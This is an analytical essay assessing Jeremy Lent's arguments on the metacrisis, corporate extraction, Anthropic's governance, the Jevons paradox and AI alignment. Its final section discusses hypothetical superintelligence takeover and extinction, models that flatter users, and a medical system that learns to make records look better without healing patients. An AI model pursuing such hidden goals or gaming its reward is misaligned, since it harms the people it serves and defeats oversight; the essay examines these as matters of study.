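# Jeremy Lent on the metacrisis, civilizational collapse and AI

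## Lent's account of the metacrisis and of civilizational collapse

Jeremy Lent is a London-born author who argues that today's ecological, economic and technological crises have shared causes. He took a degree in English literature at Cambridge and an MBA at the University of Chicago, and he once ran an internet company, according to the podcast notes for Accidental Gods' *Towards the Symbiocene*. He makes his argument in three books. *The Patterning Instinct* traces how the values of different cultures changed the course of history, *The Web of Meaning* sets modern science beside older wisdom traditions, and *Ecocivilization* (2026) proposes a different social order. Most of his evidence comes from other people's research, to which he adds a causal account that connects it.

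### What Lent means by metacrisis

In *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (2023), Lent describes a metacrisis arising from the combination of rising inequality, runaway technology, climate breakdown and accelerating ecological devastation. Researchers use the related word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that feed one another, whether or not they share a common cause. For example, a drought may raise food prices, which then help to bring down a government. Jonathan Rowson, a co-founder of the organisation Perspectiva, distinguishes the two terms in *Prefixing the World* by saying that "metacrisis" implies an underlying cause, which he takes to be "a deep and pervasive misreading of reality".

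In a 2023 essay, Lent writes that climate and ecological damage come, at the deepest level, from a worldview that separates humans from nature and treats nature as a resource. Later in the essay he blames an economic system that puts shareholder value above human needs, and he likens the corporation to a misaligned AI. He connects the two causes in an interview, Science and Nonduality's *Fractal Flourishing* (2025), where he says that the belief that people are separate individuals underlies capitalism, and that the neoliberal capitalism of the past fifty years produced the present damage.

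Which remedies could work depends on whether the economy or the worldview is the root cause. New corporate law might be enough if the root is the economy, but will probably fail if the root is the worldview and the old values remain. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for anyone who blames capitalism alone, because its planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton even though they had no shareholders. Lent can answer that the planners also saw nature as a resource, which seems right, but then capitalism is only one of several expressions of the underlying worldview. His later essays, however, put nearly all the blame on capitalism.

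### The 2017 argument for collapse

Lent set out his argument about civilizational collapse in *What Will It Really Take to Avoid Collapse?*, which the website Resilience published in December 2017. The argument rests on economic growth, and the essay does not mention AI or use the word "metacrisis".

It opens with a warning to humanity that more than 15,000 scientists from 184 countries had signed the month before. The warning was a sequel to one from 1,700 scientists in 1992. It charted carbon dioxide, temperature, ocean dead zones, fresh water, vertebrate species and forests, and nearly all of these measures had worsened since 1992. Lent was most alarmed by the chart of the world's marine catch, which peaked at 130 million tonnes in 1996 and then declined, although industrial fishing had expanded enormously. He reads this as an early case of what overuse will do elsewhere.

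Few people heard the warning. Lent writes that mainstream American media, apart from CNN, virtually ignored it, and that the network news services gave climate change a combined 50 minutes in all of 2016, 66% less than the year before. He attributes this to the few large corporations that control American media and depend on advertising, much of it from fossil fuel and agribusiness companies. The 50-minute figure is good evidence that the networks neglected climate change, but poor evidence of why they did. Lent cites no editor or internal document, and coverage would have been just as low if editors had simply thought that climate stories bored viewers.

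The essay's central argument is that the world system depends on perpetual growth in consumption and so must collide with the limits of a finite planet. Lent thinks the transnational corporations that drive this growth are built in a way that stops them from allowing the necessary changes. He calls the arrangement the largest Ponzi scheme in history because he thinks the wealth of the global elite consists almost entirely of belief in future growth. Once investors see that the growth cannot last, he writes, "the whole house of cards will come tumbling down".

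Lent supports this with a calculation based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which stood at about 23 times a year's earnings in late 2017. One divided by 23 is 4.35%, so he concludes that less than 5% of investors' wealth relates to current activity and that "the rest is based on the dream of future growth".

This confuses future earnings with future growth. Suppose a company earns $1 a share every year forever, pays all of it out and never grows. An investor who wants a yearly return of *r* will pay $1/*r* for the share. If *r* is 4.35%, the price is $23, which is exactly Lent's ratio without any growth. If *r* is 7%, the price is about $14.30, or 62% of $23. On that assumption, growth accounts for 38% of the market's value, not the more than 95% that Lent calculates. His method would also attribute more than 95% of the value of a house that sells for 23 years' rent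 to growth, even if nobody expected the rent to rise.

Part of his point still holds, because share prices in 2017 may well have depended on roughly the growth that he objects to. When earnings grow at a steady rate *g*, the price becomes 1/(*r* − *g*) times earnings, so an investor who wants 7% and pays 23 times earnings is counting on growth of about 2.7% a year. (The true figure would be higher, since companies usually have to reinvest some of their earnings to grow.) Lent reports that markets expect world output to triple by 2060, which works out at about 2.6% a year. The correction does change the size of the fall. A loss of 38% would be a severe crash, but the companies would still have their earnings afterwards, whereas a Ponzi scheme has no earnings and pays early investors with later investors' money.

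The scientists had proposed measures such as ending fossil fuel subsidies, restoring wild habitats and shifting toward plant-based food. Lent endorses these measures but doubts that the present system will deliver them. He wants people to give up consumer values first, and then to build more cooperatives, a larger commons and stronger global governance, with strict penalties for those who cause ecological harm. He cites Costa Rica as an example of another path. It has less than a fifth of American GDP per head but a higher life expectancy, and 99% of its electricity is renewable. This is decent evidence that long lives do not require American incomes, but it is little evidence about life without growth, because Costa Rica's economy has grown for decades.

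### Does three times the output need three times the resources?

Lent infers that tripled output would mean "three times as much pillaging of the world's resources". This follows only if each dollar of output keeps using as much material as it does now. Economists call a fall in material use per dollar of output decoupling. It is relative when material use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when material use stops growing or falls.

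Decoupling over the past half-century has been only relative, and slight. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 100 billion in 2020. World output grew about fourfold over the same years, so the material used per dollar of output fell by roughly half a percent a year. At that rate, tripling output by 2060 would take about 2.4 times today's materials. Keeping material use flat while output tripled would require cutting material per dollar by about 2.5% a year for four decades, several times faster than it has fallen so far. On existing trends, the UN projected that extraction would reach about 160 billion tonnes in 2060, 60% more than in 2020.

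Lent's "three times" is therefore too high, but he is right about the direction, and his argument depends mainly on that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also supports the direction of his claim, since it names growth in consumption per head as the principal issue, according to *Tackling the Environmental Crisis*.

Weight is a crude measure of harm, though, since a tonne of gravel does less damage than a tonne of coal. The evidence of decoupling is also stronger for carbon than for materials as a whole. Britain has roughly halved its territorial emissions since 1990 while its economy grew, although some of its factories moved abroad. That case contradicts the blanket claim that growth and damage rise together, but it is much harder to refute the narrower claim that no large economy has yet decoupled quickly enough across all the kinds of damage that matter.

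Lent still makes the blanket claim in *AI and Ecocivilization* (2026), appealing to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount used. He writes that companies under global capitalism turn every such improvement into more production, and that research has confirmed this for virtually every material efficiency improvement studied over fifty years. Even if this is true, it would show only that total use keeps rising, not that it rises as fast as output, which is what the 2017 essay assumed.

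This is also why Lent criticizes green growth. *We Need an Ecological Civilization Before It's Too Late* challenges the "New Growth Agenda", a programme that promises a low-carbon economy with millions more jobs and higher world GDP. Lent prefers it to the Republican Party's position but calls it "utterly insufficient" because it leaves the drivers of collapse in place.

### Ecocivilization and the opening in a breakdown

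Ecocivilization is Lent's name for a society whose institutions serve the flourishing of people and other living things, in place of extraction. He reaches it by backcasting: he describes conditions under which civilization could last indefinitely and works backward to what they would require. The P2P Foundation's *Ecocivilization* page reproduces long extracts from his essay "Toward an Ecocivilization", in which he names four structural reforms:

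- a social dividend, his term for a universal basic income, which he justifies as everyone's share in knowledge and infrastructure that earlier generations built
- corporate charters that expire after five years, with renewal in the hands of a randomly selected panel of affected people, who check the company's record on people and planet as well as profit
- citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate with expert help
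- legal rights for nature, on the model of Ecuador's 2008 constitution and New Zealand's grant of personhood to the Whanganui River

Lent insists that these four reforms must be adopted together. Without charter reform, he argues, the existing system would capture the social dividend, and without real democracy nobody would enforce the rights of nature. This may be true, but it makes his task harder. Ecuador and New Zealand could each adopt one reform because neither had to wait for the other three.

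Lent thinks breakdown gives a society the chance to adopt all of them at once. In the 2025 interview, he said it is "plain wrong" to call collapse inevitable, because complex systems are unpredictable, but he was sure that things will get worse before any transformation. He set out the theory more fully in May 2026, in *Yes, Things Are Falling Apart. Here's What That Actually Makes Possible*.

That essay begins with Japan, where the richest 1% took 20% of national income in the 1930s. Within a decade their share had fallen by more than two-thirds and the value of their estates by 98%. The wartime state doubled income taxes and restricted dividends, and inflation and bombing destroyed much of what remained. The American occupiers then broke up the family conglomerates, organised unions and imposed a 90% top rate of property tax. Lent takes the case from the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues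 that only war, revolution, pandemic or state failure has ever undone great concentrations of wealth. Lent overstates the death toll. He says that roughly a tenth of the population died, but the usual estimate is about three million out of some 72 million people, or around 4%.

Lent does not want change to come through collapse, the route Scheidel describes. He argues that earlier collapses were local and survivors could go back to the land, whereas today's civilization is one tightly coupled system whose failure would kill billions. The survivors could not easily rebuild, because earlier generations have used up the accessible coal, oil and rich ores. He concludes that reform has to come during the breakdown, before the collapse.

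To show how that could happen, he borrows the adaptive cycle, a model from the study of complex systems with four phases: rapid growth, a long and increasingly brittle conservation phase, a sudden release, and renewal. He places the modern world late in the conservation phase. Systems near a tipping point often "flicker" between extremes and recover more slowly from each shock, and small pushes can then have large effects. He compares this to a rug whose pattern you dislike. You can't change the pattern while the weave is tight, but if the rug starts to unravel by itself, you can reweave it before it comes apart. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, he argues that such change requires a crisis, strong movements and a coherent set of ideas at the same time. In 2023 he had hoped that fear of AI might provide the necessary shock.

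Japan fits this theory badly. The decisive reforms came after total defeat, from a foreign army whose own country was intact. A worldwide breakdown like the one Lent describes would leave no such outsider. The case supports Scheidel's pessimism better than it supports Lent's answer to it.

Recent history gives Lent's theory little more support. In *Jeremy Lent on Shifting Values in a Pandemic*, an interview for the economics institute INET, he discussed how Covid-19 might turn people toward community and against neoliberalism. By 2026 he was writing that no movement had yet achieved the worldwide following that transformation needs. Nat Dyer, who admires the book, notes in *Ecocivilisation in motion* that the Green New Deal came out of the 2008 crash and took a decade to enter serious political debate. Lent can reply that each of these crises lacked a movement or a finished set of ideas.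 But he could say the same of any crisis that fails to produce reform, so the theory is hard to test. It is more useful as advice to reformers, who do gain from having plans ready, than as a forecast.

### Lewis's objection

Many of Lent's reviewers are allies. The British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt calls him a soulmate in *The politics of hope in a broken world* (2026). Michael Lewis probes further in *An exchange on Jeremy Lent's essay 'Toward an Ecocivilization'* (2026), which Resilience published in November. Lewis accepts Lent's vision and asks a prior question: how do people know when the world has changed so much that they must rethink their priorities and the strategies that follow from them?

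Lewis thinks that point has come, and the evidence offered is the state of the planetary boundaries. These are limits that Earth scientists have set for nine processes that keep the planet stable, among them climate and the integrity of the living world. Humanity had crossed four of the nine by January 2015, according to *More transgressions* (2015), and six by 2023, as Mongabay's *Planetary boundary pioneer Johan Rockström awarded 2024 Tyler Prize* (2024) reports. Lewis counts seven. (Some of the rise reflects better measurement, since in 2015 scientists had not yet put a number on every boundary.)

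Lewis argues that for two centuries it was reasonable to treat the main limits on human progress as political, economic, technical and cultural, because fossil energy kept pushing the physical limits back. Burning fossil fuels has now taken humanity out of the stable conditions in which civilization developed. People can no longer assume that more knowledge, technology and organisation will keep them ahead of the consequences of their success.

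Lent's 2023 essay includes a chart of the planetary boundaries and blames the economic system for the breaches. The disagreement is over what the breaches imply, especially for backcasting, which means planning backward from a desirable future. Backcasting assumes that some path to that future is still physically possible, and each breached boundary makes that assumption less safe. A social dividend or a citizens' assembly also needs a working state and a reliable food supply, so a society that is losing either might sensibly secure those first.

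Lent's May essay provides the basis for a reply. He argues that the whole system must change quickly because the damage could become irreversible, and the existing system will keep breaching boundaries whatever emergency measures people take. The breach of seven out of nine boundaries does not show whether emergency measures or system change should come first. That depends on how much time is left and how quickly institutions can change, and Lent's theory, in which unpredictability is a virtue, includes no estimate of either.

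## AI as an accelerant of corporate extraction

Lent's 2017 essay on collapse does not discuss AI, but at about the same time he compared AI with the corporation in *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation*, which Resilience and ZNetwork published. There he argues that people who fear a runaway AI have overlooked one that already exists. By July 2026 he was making a different claim, that AI speeds up the harm corporations already do. The later claim is easier to defend because it does not require a corporation to be an AI.

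### The corporation as an artificial intelligence

The 2017 essay starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Its only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory. The danger comes from combining enormous power with a goal that leaves out human welfare, and Lent thinks corporations already combine the two. The law creates them to maximize returns for investors. They can exist forever and cannot go to prison, and the largest can move their factories to wherever unions are weakest and environmental rules are loosest.

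Kuipers (2012) had already made this comparison, describing corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. But Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, whereas Lent says the futurists are right to worry.

Two of Lent's supporting claims do not hold up. He quotes Abraham Lincoln as warning, shortly before his death, that "corporations have been enthroned". Historians regard the quotation as spurious. Its first known appearance in print came more than twenty years after Lincoln died, and his private secretary, John Nicolay, called it a forgery. Lent also writes that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations. The number appears to come from the campaign group Global Justice Now, which in 2016 compared companies' sales with governments' revenue. A government's revenue is only part of its country's economy, so this method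 understates the size of countries' economies. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman made a fairer comparison for the year 2000, using the value companies added and national GDP, and counted 37 corporations in the top 100. That is still a lot of corporate power, but far short of Lent's claim that corporations have "literally taken over the world".

The analogy itself has bigger problems. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, the reference site that AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, grants that corporations far outperform individuals on work that divides into many parallel pieces, such as designing an airliner. But in 2010, even a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than pick its best player. AISafety.info makes the same point about speed and quality of thought. No number of employees could write an operating system in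 a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity.

Corporations also consist of people, who have their own interests. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal prosecution, and even a tobacco company's staff would object to being killed for the company's goal. Every corporation also has to contend with rival companies, governments and the public, who think as fast as it does. A superintelligence might face none of these checks. Arbital therefore treats "corporations are the real danger" as a change of subject unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely, which Lent had not done in 2017.

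Lent can reply, correctly, that a corporation does not have to be brilliant to do great damage. His argument needs only that corporations pursue the single goal of profit, but that goal is less fixed than he suggests. The US Supreme Court observed in its 2014 *Hobby Lobby* decision that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else, though competition may still push them to do so.

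AI could make the analogy stronger than it was in 2017. Nearly all the checks on a corporation that Arbital lists depend on it being made of people, and a company that hands its work to AI systems has fewer employees who might refuse an order, leak a document or slow things down. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that year that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research.

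In 2017, Lent proposed fairly mild remedies. He pointed to worker-owned cooperatives such as Mondragon in Spain, which had revenues above €12 billion, and to B Corp certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards, which more than 2,000 companies then held. He wanted governments to grant charters only to companies that adopted a "triple bottom line" of social, environmental and financial results, and shareholders to be able to sue companies that broke their own standards. These remedies assume that a corporation with a better charter would behave better, which is harder to believe given his later position.

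### Windigo's Law

In his July 2026 essay *AI and Ecocivilization*, Lent proposes Windigo's Law, named after a mythical monster whose hunger grows as it feeds: "Capital will never cease to exploit any new opportunity" in its search for greater returns. In his example of a new company, an entrepreneur with a good idea can get funding only if investors expect a large profit. If the idea succeeds, the founders come under pressure to make money from it quickly and stay ahead of competitors. Lent writes that even the best-intentioned project gives way to these pressures if it develops within capitalism.

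This argument contains two claims of very different strength. The first, about capital as a whole, is that somebody will take any legal and profitable opportunity. That is close to a truism, and a counterexample would be a large, well-known and lawful source of profit that every investor left alone for years. The second is that every well-meaning company will give in. A single company that kept giving up substantial returns for its mission, under real competition, and survived would be enough to refute it.

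Anthropic is worth examining because its founders designed it to resist this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form close to the reformed charter that Lent wanted in 2017. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share gives its trustees no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that ordinary shareholders generally cannot change the result of any vote.

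So impatient shareholders cannot simply vote for faster profits, which blocks one of the routes Lent describes. But the trust is weaker than its board majority suggests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors outright. The trust also nominates a fourth, but the founders will probably control the committee that must consent to the appointment. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Few of the lawsuits that Lent imagined in 2017 would meet that threshold.

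A company's finances can also put pressure on it, regardless of who elects its board. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share sale, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills of that size has to keep selling.

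Anthropic's record so far is mixed, and the two clearest episodes both date from February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That February it dropped the promise, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is almost exactly what Lent's law predicts, and it happened before Anthropic had any public shareholders.

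The other episode does not fit the law well. Anthropic refused a term that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

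Lent could say that the refusal was good business because it pleased employees and customers who care about such things, and perhaps it was. But if accepting a contract and refusing it both count as pursuing returns, no behavior could contradict the law. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth does not settle the matter either, because it concerns what they do with the returns after the company earns them.

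A long and expensive delay would be a better test of Lent's claim about good intentions. Sharma imagines a safety team that wants more testing when customers already expect delivery, and asks who can insist on missing the revenue target. If Anthropic held back a finished model for many months while rivals sold similar ones, and remained a leading company afterwards, that would be strong evidence against Lent's claim. For now the claim looks too strong but roughly right about the direction of the pressure. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

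Even if one company held back, its rivals could still take the opportunity. Only a rule that binds all of them can prevent this, and governments have imposed such a rule at least once, on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were profitable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the evidence that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010.

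Companies did keep looking for returns. DuPont and others sold replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. Windigo's Law describes quite well what the companies tried to do, but it would have poorly predicted what happened to the ozone layer.

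Lent needs the forecast to conclude that AI will intensify extraction, whatever its potential benefits, as long as it develops within the current system. But the CFC ban happened within that system. He could reply that regulation acts on capitalism from outside, but then the law means only that capital does harm where nobody stops it. That supports better regulation much more strongly than it supports replacing the whole economy. CFCs were an easy case, because a handful of companies made most of them and substitutes were available. AI is worth far more to the companies and governments that would have to restrain it.

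### The Jevons paradox in numbers

Lent rejects the hope that AI will reduce environmental harm by making industry more efficient. He thinks that under capitalism such gains "inevitably" increase total resource use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

Suppose a task takes 1 unit of energy and people carry out 100 tasks, so they use 100 units. An improvement then halves the energy per task to 0.5. If people still carried out 100 tasks, they would save 50 units, but cheaper tasks usually mean more of them. Economists call the share of the expected saving that disappears in this way the rebound:

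rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

| Tasks after the improvement | Energy used | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 125 | −25 | 150% |

Only the last row shows the Jevons paradox. At 150 tasks, people do more but still use a quarter less energy than before. Lent's argument requires the rebound to exceed 100% every time.

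Whether greater energy efficiency raises total energy use depends largely on how much of a task's cost is energy. If energy is the whole cost, halving the energy each task uses halves the price, and total energy use rises only if demand more than doubles. This is plausible for a cheap new service that people have only begun to use. If energy is a fifth of the cost, the price falls by only 10%, but demand would still have to more than double, which happens with very few products.

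The fifty-year evidence that Lent cites for the paradox seems to come from a 2017 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*. They worked out how fast technology would have to improve for total material use to fall despite rising demand, and compared the result with data on 57 materials and technologies, including ammonia, polyester, transistors and solar cells. Total use was not falling for any of them. They searched further and found six materials whose use had fallen. Most were toxic substances, such as asbestos, that governments had restricted, and another was wool, which lost its market to synthetic fibres.

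This is good evidence that efficiency has rarely been enough to reduce total use, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase, because populations and incomes were growing too. Suppose that growth alone would have raised the 100 tasks to 300. Without the improvement, people would have used 300 units of energy. With it, they carry out 400 tasks at 0.5 units each and use 200. Total use has doubled, but the improvement still saved 100 units, and the rebound was only 33%. This is not a case of the paradox, though Lent treats every case of rising use as one.

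Studies that try to isolate the effect partly support him. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that rebound across a whole economy may wipe out more than half of the expected energy savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated that rebound in the United States offset roughly 100% of the savings within about four years. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency improvement. They give reason to doubt that efficiency alone will cut energy use much, but they don't show that the paradox is inevitable.

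AI's own electricity use may be one of the better candidates. The International Energy Agency projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for roughly three-quarters of the increase. That is growth of about 16% a year in data centers' total use, while the energy needed for a given AI task is falling quickly. If the energy per task halved every year, the number of tasks would have to grow about 2.3-fold annually to reach the projected total.

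The agency projects that demand will grow faster than efficiency. The projection does not separate demand caused by efficiency gains from demand caused by companies building larger models and finding new uses for them. It also excludes any energy that AI saves or wastes elsewhere in the economy.

Lent also applies the paradox to fusion power, where it fits poorly. If fusion replaced coal, people could use more energy and still emit less carbon. Cheap fusion might well help them mine and build more, which would worry Lent for reasons other than the climate.

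### Digital feudalism and the public sphere

Lent expects AI to worsen two harms that he already blames on large technology companies. The first is the loss of workers' bargaining power. He argues that earlier machines eliminated particular jobs while new industries created others, but that AI, as it moves into robots, threatens office and manual work at the same time. A small elite would then own the productive systems and everyone else would lose the power to strike, an outcome he calls "digital feudalism".

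The name understates Lent's forecast. Medieval lords needed peasants to work the land, so labor shortages after the Black Death strengthened the peasants' bargaining position, but the owners in Lent's future need hardly anyone. In a filing that Nolan quotes, Anthropic acknowledges part of the concern, saying that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries.

Lent's evidence about the present is weaker. He writes that over a third of US workers are gig workers and links this to people who depend on digital platforms for a living. Surveys that produce such figures usually count anyone who did freelance work in the past year, including a well-paid consultant or a teacher who tutors at weekends. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about people's main job, and in July 2023 it found that 7.4% of workers were independent contractors, most of whom preferred that arrangement.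 When the bureau measured work through apps and websites in 2017, it found that about 1% of workers did it. Counting side jobs would raise that number, and it has probably grown since, but not to a third.

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. HRD America reported that the US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs. *Fortune* reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count may miss much of AI's effect, because it doesn't include jobs lost when companies stop hiring junior staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations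 most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

Lent is therefore extrapolating from an early and still small effect. This evidence doesn't refute him, because his forecast concerns systems that can also do the new jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to. The step from job losses to feudalism also depends on politics, since citizens can still vote to tax the owners even if they can no longer strike.

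The second harm is to public debate. Lent argues that platforms earn advertising money by holding people's attention, that false stories hold it better, and that algorithms therefore promote them. Propagandists exploit this, which further raises engagement and profits. AI adds fabricated voices and video, along with personalized content that inflames each person's existing beliefs. He predicts "a kind of collective psychosis", in which people no longer share enough common reality to reason together.

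Lent supports the argument by claiming that false news reaches six times as many people as true news. This looks like a misreading of a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, which is a difference in speed rather than audience size. False stories also spread further. The most successful 1% of them reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

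The study gives less support to the rest of his argument. Most of the data come from before Twitter began ranking its main feed by algorithm in 2016, and automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate. The study concludes that people themselves preferred to share the false ones, perhaps because they were more novel. Changing who owns the platforms would leave that preference in place, though a platform could do more or less to encourage it.

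AI can also work against false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each talk to a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory with evidence. The experiment counts against the idea that AI must drive people further apart, but it doesn't weaken Lent's worry about commercial incentives, because a company that sells advertising might give the model very different instructions.

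## Alignment, intelligence and the dangers Lent treats as specific to AI

A company can use an AI system to exploit its workers or flood a public debate, even if the system does exactly what the company wants. A system that doesn't do what the company wants creates a separate danger. Researchers call the task of making an AI system pursue goals compatible with human welfare the alignment problem. Lent wrote about it in his June 2023 essay on integrated intelligence, published by Resilience.

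### Lent's case for restricting AI

Lent accepts the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. He quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". If such a machine's goals conflicted with human survival, people might die as a side effect, much as human activity is driving orangutans toward extinction. In Lent's example, a superintelligence alters the atmosphere to increase its processing speed and leaves the planet unable to support life.

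Some of his evidence that this process had begun is weak. He writes that a model trained to answer questions in English suddenly answered them in Persian, and that nobody knows why. But developers usually train a model on web text in many languages before they teach it to answer questions, so its training data most likely included plenty of Persian. The skill of answering questions had carried over from English to Persian, which is interesting but far from a machine redesigning itself.

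Lent endorses policies including labels on AI-generated material, publication of the source code of new systems, and a legal presumption that a new model is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as with medicines. He also wants a UN panel to recommend further rules. (The UN created a panel of 40 scientists in 2025, but it informs governments and does not prescribe policy.) Overall, he wants to restrict AI's further empowerment until researchers have satisfactorily solved alignment. Publishing source code works against that aim, because it would help anyone who wanted to keep making AI more powerful before then.

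The restriction might also never end. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that nobody can perfectly align a generally intelligent agent, even in principle, any more than parents can perfectly align a child. Minai would settle for behavior that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. Lent doesn't say whether that would count as a solution.

### What should AI be aligned with?

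Lent argues that the alignment problem mixes two questions: what people need to flourish, and how to make AI serve those needs. He thinks work on alignment is "destined to go nowhere" until researchers have a solid account of flourishing.

Lent draws that account from the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, who held that human needs are the same everywhere but the ways of meeting them vary. Max-Neef listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. (Lent says ten, perhaps because Max-Neef considered adding transcendence.) Lent adds that lasting human welfare depends on healthy ecosystems.

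The list is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't include a way to choose between needs when they conflict. An AI running a care home, for example, might have to decide whether to lock the doors at night. Locking them would protect residents who wander but take freedom from everyone else. Max-Neef wanted communities to settle such matters themselves, so an AI that settled them alone would deny people participation, one of the nine needs.

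Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want much the same thing as Lent, and several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They compare today's alignment research to a psychology that studies illness and ignores the good life. A model can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users, who may prefer flattery to the truth. Safety rules also contain value judgments that people rarely notice. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help a factory farm run more efficiently, which is the sort of blind spot that worries Lent.

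Philosophers have defined well-being as pleasure, as getting what one wants, as having certain goods whether or not one wants them, and as the exercise of virtues. Max-Neef's needs fit the third definition best. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among these theories, because an AI with one theory built in could push people toward it in the name of benevolence. They want users to authorize the guidance they receive. A student might ask a tutoring system to withhold answers until she has tried the problem herself, but it would be paternalistic for the system to do so against her wishes. Lent also wants to include the living world, where consent works less well because a river, for example, can't authorize anything.

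The paper contradicts Lent on which alignment work should come first. It treats intent alignment, getting a system to do what people intend, as a necessary building block. If engineers can't manage that, they are unlikely to align a system with something as complicated as flourishing. People also don't need to agree on a theory of the good life to agree that an AI shouldn't break into a hospital's computers.

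Even with a perfect account of flourishing, a model may learn the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one during training. Lent does not discuss this technical problem. For example, a medical system that earns rewards when patients' records improve might learn to make the records look better without making the patients healthier. Alignment researchers had also considered what AI should aim for. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lent quotes on the danger of extinction, proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Lent is right that an obedient AI is not necessarily a good one, but researchers can work on obedience without first settling what a good AI should aim for.

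### Conceptual and animate intelligence

Lent thinks AI researchers also misunderstand intelligence, which he defines as the ability to perceive or infer information and apply it to adaptive behavior. He uses "conceptual intelligence" for abstract, analytical thought, the kind that IQ tests measure. Animate intelligence is the capacity to sense, feel and adapt, which he says humans share with all life, even single cells, which admit some molecules, keep out others and repair themselves. He calls the two working together integrated intelligence, and he thinks compassion and wisdom come from it. He finds the same idea in traditional Chinese philosophy, where *tiren* means knowing something with the whole body and mind.

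The biological evidence for this varies in quality. Nobody disputes that cells sense and respond to their surroundings. But Lent also writes that plants act intentionally and allocate resources as a community, and cites research on the fungal threads that link tree roots. Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field studies of these networks in 2023 and concluded that popular claims about them went well beyond the evidence.

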